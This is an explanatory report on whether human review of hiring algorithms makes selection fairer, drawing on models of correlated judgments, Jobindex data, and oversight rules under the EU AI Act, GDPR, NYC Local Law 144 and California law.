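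### Why a like-minded reviewer adds little

A second judge is useful for catching the first one's mistakes, but cannot catch the mistakes they both make. Suppose 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable people apply. The algorithm and the manager each approve 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable ones, and the company hires the people both approve.

| The manager's mistakes | Suitable people hired | Unsuitable people hired | Share of hires who are suitable |
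|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the algorithm's | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Independent of the algorithm's | 64 | 4 | 94% |

The review changes nothing if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the algorithm. If their mistakes are independent, the review removes 16 of the 20 unsuitable people but also rejects 16 suitable ones, so the company may need more applicants to fill its vacancies.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove a similar result for their model. If the accuracy of the algorithm and of the manager is held fixed, the average quality of hires is highest when their scores are unrelated. As the scores agree more, quality is certain to fall until agreement reaches a limit, which depends on how similar the two are in accuracy.

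However, two good judges of the same candidates cannot always give unrelated scores, because both are tracking true quality. If each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.28. A company should therefore look for an accurate algorithm that relies on different evidence from its managers, rather than one that merely disagrees with them.

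This may be hard to achieve if the second reviewer is also an AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger and more accurate language models tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. An employer that has one model check another's shortlist may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

### Estimates from eight technology companies

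Parasurama and Ipeirotis used recruitment records from eight US technology companies to estimate how closely screening and managers' decisions agree. In a May 2025 version of their paper, the data cover 799,108 applications for 3,608 job postings. A typical posting attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received an offer.

The records show only whether each person passed a stage, so the researchers had to estimate the scores. They trained one language model to predict the screening decision from an applicant's CV and the job details, and another to predict the hiring manager's decision after the first interview. Managers had interviewed only people who passed the screening, so the researchers gave more weight to interviewees who had been unlikely to pass it, to correct for this. They then ranked the applicants for each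 job by each prediction and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The average correlation was 0.43. It tended to be higher for jobs that depend on technical skills, probably because these are easier to judge from a CV. The researchers used the estimates for each job to simulate a balanced shortlist. The last column of the table shows the simulated share of women among finalists, the people who get past the first interview.

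| Type of job | Average correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
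| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The simulation includes only jobs for which most applicants were men, so women are 31% of applicants here, compared with 40% in the full data. Without a balanced shortlist, their share would have stayed at 31%. The balanced shortlist added 19 percentage points, and about half of that gain remained after the manager chose whom to hire. In engineering, it added 27 points, of which 13 remained.

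Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between types of job mainly to the correlation, but their figures do not clearly support this. Finance and legal jobs started with the same share of women and ended with almost the same share, although finance had the highest correlation in the table and legal jobs the lowest. Engineering had a correlation close to the average, so its low final share of women probably has more to do with how few women applied, since filling half of the shortlist from a smaller pool of women requires a lower bar.

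A separate analysis of 254 postings supports the predicted effect of the correlation. After accounting for women's share of applicants, the researchers found that women's estimated share of finalists was lower where the two scores agreed more. Because this share was an estimate, the analysis checks the model's logic but doesn't provide evidence from real balanced shortlists.

The correlation of 0.43 is also uncertain. The estimated manager's score uses only the CV and the job details, while a real manager learns more in the interview. She would then agree less with the algorithm, and more of the shortlist's balance would carry through to the people hired. The two language models learned from the same kind of text, and any errors they share would affect the estimate. The model that predicted managers' decisions was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than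 guessing and 1 is perfect.

The simulation stops at the first interview. Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that the later stages are unbiased and that women's share therefore stays at 41% until the offer. But in their model, the women among the finalists still have lower algorithm scores on average than the men, so a later interviewer who partly agrees with the algorithm would reduce women's share again, to below 41%, even without any bias.

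Parasurama and Ipeirotis also assume in their model that managers judge candidates the same way whether or not the shortlist is balanced. They acknowledge that a manager who knows about the policy might start to doubt the women on the list, including those who would have been on it anyway.

### Shortlisting people the manager would overlook

An algorithm's training data affects how closely its recommendations match the manager's judgments. Companies usually train screening algorithms on past screening decisions because these are plentiful. Training on managers' decisions would make the match as close as possible, and so weaken the effect of a balanced shortlist the most. Training on job performance would make the algorithm better at predicting candidates' quality, but the company could not control how closely the recommendations matched managers' judgments.

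Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a "complementary" algorithm, meant to find competitive candidates whom managers are likely to overlook. It predicts each applicant's quality and the score the manager will give them. It still shortlists equal numbers of women and men with high predicted quality, but chooses them so that the manager is likely to rate the two groups about equally. For example, if two women have similar predicted quality, it would favour the one the manager is likely to rate higher. This reduces the disadvantage that women on a balanced shortlist otherwise face at the next stage.

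The researchers used applicants' estimated scores to simulate seven screening methods. The complementary algorithm consistently produced the highest share of women among hires, ahead of an ordinary balanced shortlist. Methods that equalised error rates between women and men made little difference, because the screening model's error rates were already similar. A shortlist with the same share of women as the applicant pool slightly lowered the share of women hired, because the companies' screeners had been passing women at a higher rate than men and matching the pool removed that advantage.

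In simulations, the complementary algorithm reduced the expected quality of hires only slightly. The companies' records did not include job performance, so the researchers generated artificial quality scores under various assumptions about how well the algorithm and the manager predict quality.

The simulation probably also overstates the gain in diversity. The simulated manager chose people by the same predicted scores that the algorithm had used to build the shortlist, so the algorithm's predictions matched her preferences exactly. A real algorithm would often mispredict a real manager's preferences.

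Managers may not want such an algorithm either. Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that hiring managers often expect AI to reproduce their own decisions. A manager who receives candidates she would not have picked may conclude that the software is bad, as some Jobindex recruiters did at first, and stop using it if she can.

### Evidence that different judges help

Nobody has tested the complementary algorithm in real hiring, but one company did assign shortlisting and hiring to different people. In *Who Shortlists?*, Sarabi and Lehmann studied a multinational corporation that transferred shortlisting from hiring managers to its HR departments. Managers had previously reviewed their own shortlists, so the change introduced a second point of view. Sarabi and Lehmann estimate that the hiring of women increased by 9.2% afterwards, although the company was not trying to increase it.

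This fits the idea that a different judge helps, but the model's main result does not explain it, because that result concerns shortlists with a lower bar for women and this company did not set one. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025) gives another explanation, that managers short of time had relied on colleagues' recommendations and on assumptions about who would fit in. HR staff may have been less biased at this stage.

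*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025), a randomised experiment in another field, gives more direct evidence. It examined decisions about whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment. Workers with an algorithm's support made better and more equitable decisions than the workers or the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm made workers less likely to investigate Black children, especially those it scored as low-risk. The workers prevented some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm would have caused.

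How well people catch an algorithm's mistakes depends on more than its accuracy. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026), reviewers looked for pairs of faces that software had wrongly matched. They caught many of these errors, but their success varied significantly between algorithms with similar error rates. An employer choosing between two equally accurate recommenders could test which one's mistakes its recruiters are better at catching.

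### Which disagreements correct a skewed list

Jobindex's slates are not balanced, so the main result of the two-stage model does not apply to them directly. If an algorithm underrates women, they face a higher bar than men, whereas on a balanced slate they face a lower one. Whether the recruiter corrects this depends on how her judgement differs from the algorithm's. Parasurama and Ipeirotis allow for such a bias in their equations but set it to zero.

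Suppose that 100 women and 100 men are equally qualified, and that an algorithm underrates the women so much that it shortlists 10 of them and 30 men. A recruiter then contacts the 20 people on the list whom she rates highest:

| How the recruiter ranks people | Women contacted | Men contacted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the algorithm, including its bias | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| With no relation to the algorithm's ranking | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
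| Like the algorithm, but without its bias | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

Disagreement by itself does little to correct the skew here. A recruiter with unrelated opinions passes it on, because she doesn't notice that the women on the list are better than the men. The recruiter who fully corrects it agrees with the algorithm about everything except the penalty for women. Human review therefore adds most to fairness when the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm where it is biased. A recommender trained to copy recruiters is likely to learn their biases along with their expertise, so their review is closer to the first row.

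### How alike are Jobindex's recruiters and recommender?

The recommender at Jobindex learned partly from recruiters' choices, because only people whom a recruiter had contacted could send the replies used to train it. In an earlier study of the portal's data, *Effectiveness of job title based embeddings on résumé to job ad recommendation* (Kaya and Bogers, 2021), recruiters had contacted an average of 18.4 people per job, of whom 2.4 replied positively and 5.1 negatively. The replies reflect both the recruiter's view of who is suitable and the candidate's interest in the job. The candidate's interest gives the recommender some information beyond recruiters' choices.

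Recruiters chose women from the slate at a higher rate than they chose men. This also suggests that recruiters assess candidates differently from the algorithm, although rank and the job mix could explain the higher rate instead.

Hiding names may be one reason for any difference. Today's recruiters may not share a bias that the recommender learned from their predecessors, who could see names and photos. If so, retraining the recommender on recent contacts could make its slates fairer, but would also leave recruiters with less to correct.

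Jobindex could directly measure how often recruiters and the recommender find the same people. For jobs where recruiters did not look at the slate, it could count how many of the people they contacted were on it. The slate could not have influenced those choices. Kaya and Bogers do not report this figure.

The model also fits Jobindex poorly because it assumes that anyone the algorithm leaves out has no chance of a job, while a recruiter at Jobindex can still find that person by searching. This changes the effect of agreement between the algorithm and the recruiter. If the algorithm ranks candidates much as she would, it mostly suggests people she would have found anyway, so it can add more to her search when its rankings differ from hers.

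The model fits the next step better, when an employer chooses among the applicants. Suppose Jobindex contacted equal numbers of women and men about a job in a field with few women, and both groups were equally likely to apply. If the recruiter had chosen whom to contact by guessing what the employer would like, her ranking would be close to the employer's, and much of the balance could disappear when the employer chose. Many of the American recruiters Fernandez Cruz interviewed worked roughly this way.

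## What the rules count as human oversight in hiring

The EU's AI Act requires employers that rank candidates with software to assign a person to oversee it. Under the EU's data protection law and New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers can avoid some or all of the rules if their staff make the decisions themselves. Whether an employer meets the requirement or qualifies for the exemption depends largely on what reviewers do with the software's list, but few employers have to record this.

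### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting or selecting people. The software is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has "no effect on the classification", and a provider (the company that supplies the software) cannot avoid the classification just by requiring a person to take part.

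The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that searches an agency's CV database using criteria recruiters enter, then produces a shortlist. Jobindex's recommender closely resembles this tool. Another example is a ranking tool whose suggestions recruiters may override or supplement. Jobindex's recommender would therefore probably count as high-risk, even though recruiters are free to ignore the candidates it suggests.

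Under the Act's provision on human oversight, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, and to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, as a recruiter does when skipping a slate.

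The studies suggest that the other abilities are harder to ensure. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, a biased AI shifted professionals' choices despite a warning. Most people who saw biased scores in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment did not report the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause it. Time pressure, which the employer controls, is one such cause. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce because it concerns what overseers are aware of.

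The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the employer or agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell candidates that it is using the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may show whether a recruiter opened the slate, but Article 26 sets no minimum reading time and does not require anyone to record how carefully the recruiter read it.

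Companies may lack even a basic record of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

None of these duties applies to recruitment software yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private portal could therefore keep an older recommender exempt for years by avoiding significant design changes.

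The same regulation weakened employers' duty to train staff in AI, which was already in force. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation also allows employers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer could use this data to find a bias that no single reviewer would notice, but is not obliged to look for one.

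### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to hiring. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then a person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

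The word "solely" could have left a large loophole, because an employer could have someone approve every result without reading it. Guidance from European data protection authorities closes part of this loophole by requiring that human involvement be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people could lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another issued the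 decision. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as linking meaningful human intervention to fairness.

The case was about credit, but the reasoning could extend to a vendor that scores job applicants. If an employer automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff score, carefully reviewing the remaining applicants does not help those it rejected. The reasoning applies less clearly to Jobindex, because its recruiters find most of their contacts by searching. It is also unclear whether failing to hear about one job is a significant enough effect to count.

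A test for heavy reliance on algorithmic advice would probably miss the kind of influence found in the European experiment, where professionals mostly ignored the advice, but it still changed the gender balance of their choices.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The original proposal would have covered most such tools, but the final law applies only to those that substantially assist or replace human decision-making, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

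The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that weighs the score equally with several other factors is outside the law. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. Software that searches a database for people who have not applied, as Jobindex's does, would therefore fall outside the law however much recruiters relied on it.

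Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched employers' websites and found only 13 distinct audit reports. They call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided the law does not apply.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary of the audit posted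 by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement would not change what the audits measure. Auditors calculate how often the tool selects people from each group, or scores them above the median, and divide each group's rate by the highest rate. They do not have to report whom the recruiter chose, so an employer's published figures would be the same whether its recruiters corrected a skewed list or made it worse.

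An audit based on the median can also miss a gap among the highest scorers, who are the people an employer is likely to see. Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and only 5 of them are women, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the US guidelines. All of these low ratios were for groups defined by race, alone or combined with sex. The law does not require employers to act on such a result.

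Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the figure was 28%. Some audits used invented data because the employer had too little of its own. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results don't show how the tool treats real people.

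### How an overall audit can hide differences between jobs

Local Law 144 also allows auditors to pool data from different jobs and employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, shows how much this can conceal. It describes 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. One vendor's AI labelled every application "recommend" or "do not recommend".

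When the researchers pooled all the recommendations, they found no adverse impact. When they examined each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the AI recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. An invented example with two jobs shows how both results can be true:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
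|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The tool's bias toward Black applicants for warehouse work does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. An employer that hires only for finance could still rely on the pooled audit.

The Stanford figures describe the AI's recommendations. The researchers estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the AI had recommended all groups at the same rate. This estimate assumes that employers follow the recommendations. If recruiters often overrule them, the effect on who advances could be smaller or larger.

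### Mobley v. Workday and California's rules

American discrimination law mostly concerns results, so human review does not by itself exempt an employer. In the best-known test case, Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination based on age, race, sex or disability. As of November 2026, the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*).

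In 2024 the court allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use it. It reasoned that Workday's tools allegedly take part in hiring decisions by rejecting some candidates and recommending others, unlike a spreadsheet that filters out people over 40. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The next major hearing, on whether the case can become a full class action, is on 9 March 2027.

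None of the rulings Strydom describes depends on whether a recruiter looked at Workday's output. That could still become an issue, because the court has not decided whether any gap between groups comes from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences. Answering that would require comparing the software's recommendations with employers' choices, as Kaya and Bogers did at Jobindex. The comparison will be difficult, because the court found that the applicant data belongs to the employers and refused to make Workday hand it over.

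California's privacy regulations on automated decisions do depend on human review. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply when software replaces human decision-making, or when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition comes closer than the other rules to describing careful review.

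The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply even to software that only "facilitates" a human decision, and they require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years.

### Skipping, glancing and reviewing carefully

The table applies these rules to one employer that uses software to rank job applicants. Some answers are interpretations that no court has tested.

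| Rule | Recruiter skips the list | Recruiter glances at it | Recruiter reviews it carefully | Must anyone record which occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Allowed, but the employer's duties remain | Not expressly forbidden if the recruiter is trained and can override the list | Meets the aim of the rule | No, but the employer must keep any automatic logs |
| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply if the ranking had no influence | Probably applies if the ranking in effect decides | Does not apply, except to people the software had already rejected | Not specifically, but the employer must be able to show that it complies |
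| Local Law 144 | Does not apply if nobody uses the ranking | Applies if the ranking outweighs everything else | Applies only if the ranking still outweighs everything else | No |
| California privacy rules | Do not apply if nobody uses the ranking | Probably apply | Do not apply if the recruiter has the required knowledge and authority | Not for each decision |
| US discrimination law | Applies | Applies | Applies | No |

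If a rule exempts employers who carefully review an algorithm's recommendations, an employer has a reason to call a glance careful review, and usually nobody has the records to contradict it. The AI Act avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the review is careful. But an employer could meet much of its oversight duty under the Act by assigning a trained recruiter who rarely opens the list.

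These rules also do not distinguish recruiters who make the outcome fairer from those who make it less fair. The Swedish retailer's managers, who made a proportionate list less diverse, would probably pass most tests of meaningful involvement.

### The case for and against requiring review

Some arguments for mandatory review hold even if it doesn't make selection fairer. A named reviewer can be held accountable for rejecting a candidate. A reviewer can also consider context. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings. A recruiter might similarly learn the reason for a gap in a CV. Review also matters for candidates' right to contest a decision, which is of little use unless a person has the authority to change it.

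These benefits are weaker in sourcing. People cannot contest a decision they never hear about, and a recruiter who skims 100 summaries is unlikely to learn why anyone took a career break.

The main objection is that mandatory review gives false assurance. The experiments with biased recommendations found that people can pass on much of an algorithm's bias. Their presence still makes the process look safe. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. The legal scholar Ben Green, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise flawed systems and shift the blame for them onto front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to first show that the oversight works.

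Corrêa and colleagues still favour oversight, but conclude that the AI Act only partly turns its aims into duties. They criticise how it divides responsibility between providers and deployers, and note that it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

The disagreement is partly about what would replace the reviewer. At Jobindex, removing the recruiters and contacting the recommender's top picks would have left women further from parity, so evidence that reviewers are imperfect is not enough to justify automation. That evidence is still a reason not to accept a reviewer's presence as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future audits examine hiring tools within the whole process, including how people respond to them. Such audits could show whether a particular employer's reviewers help.
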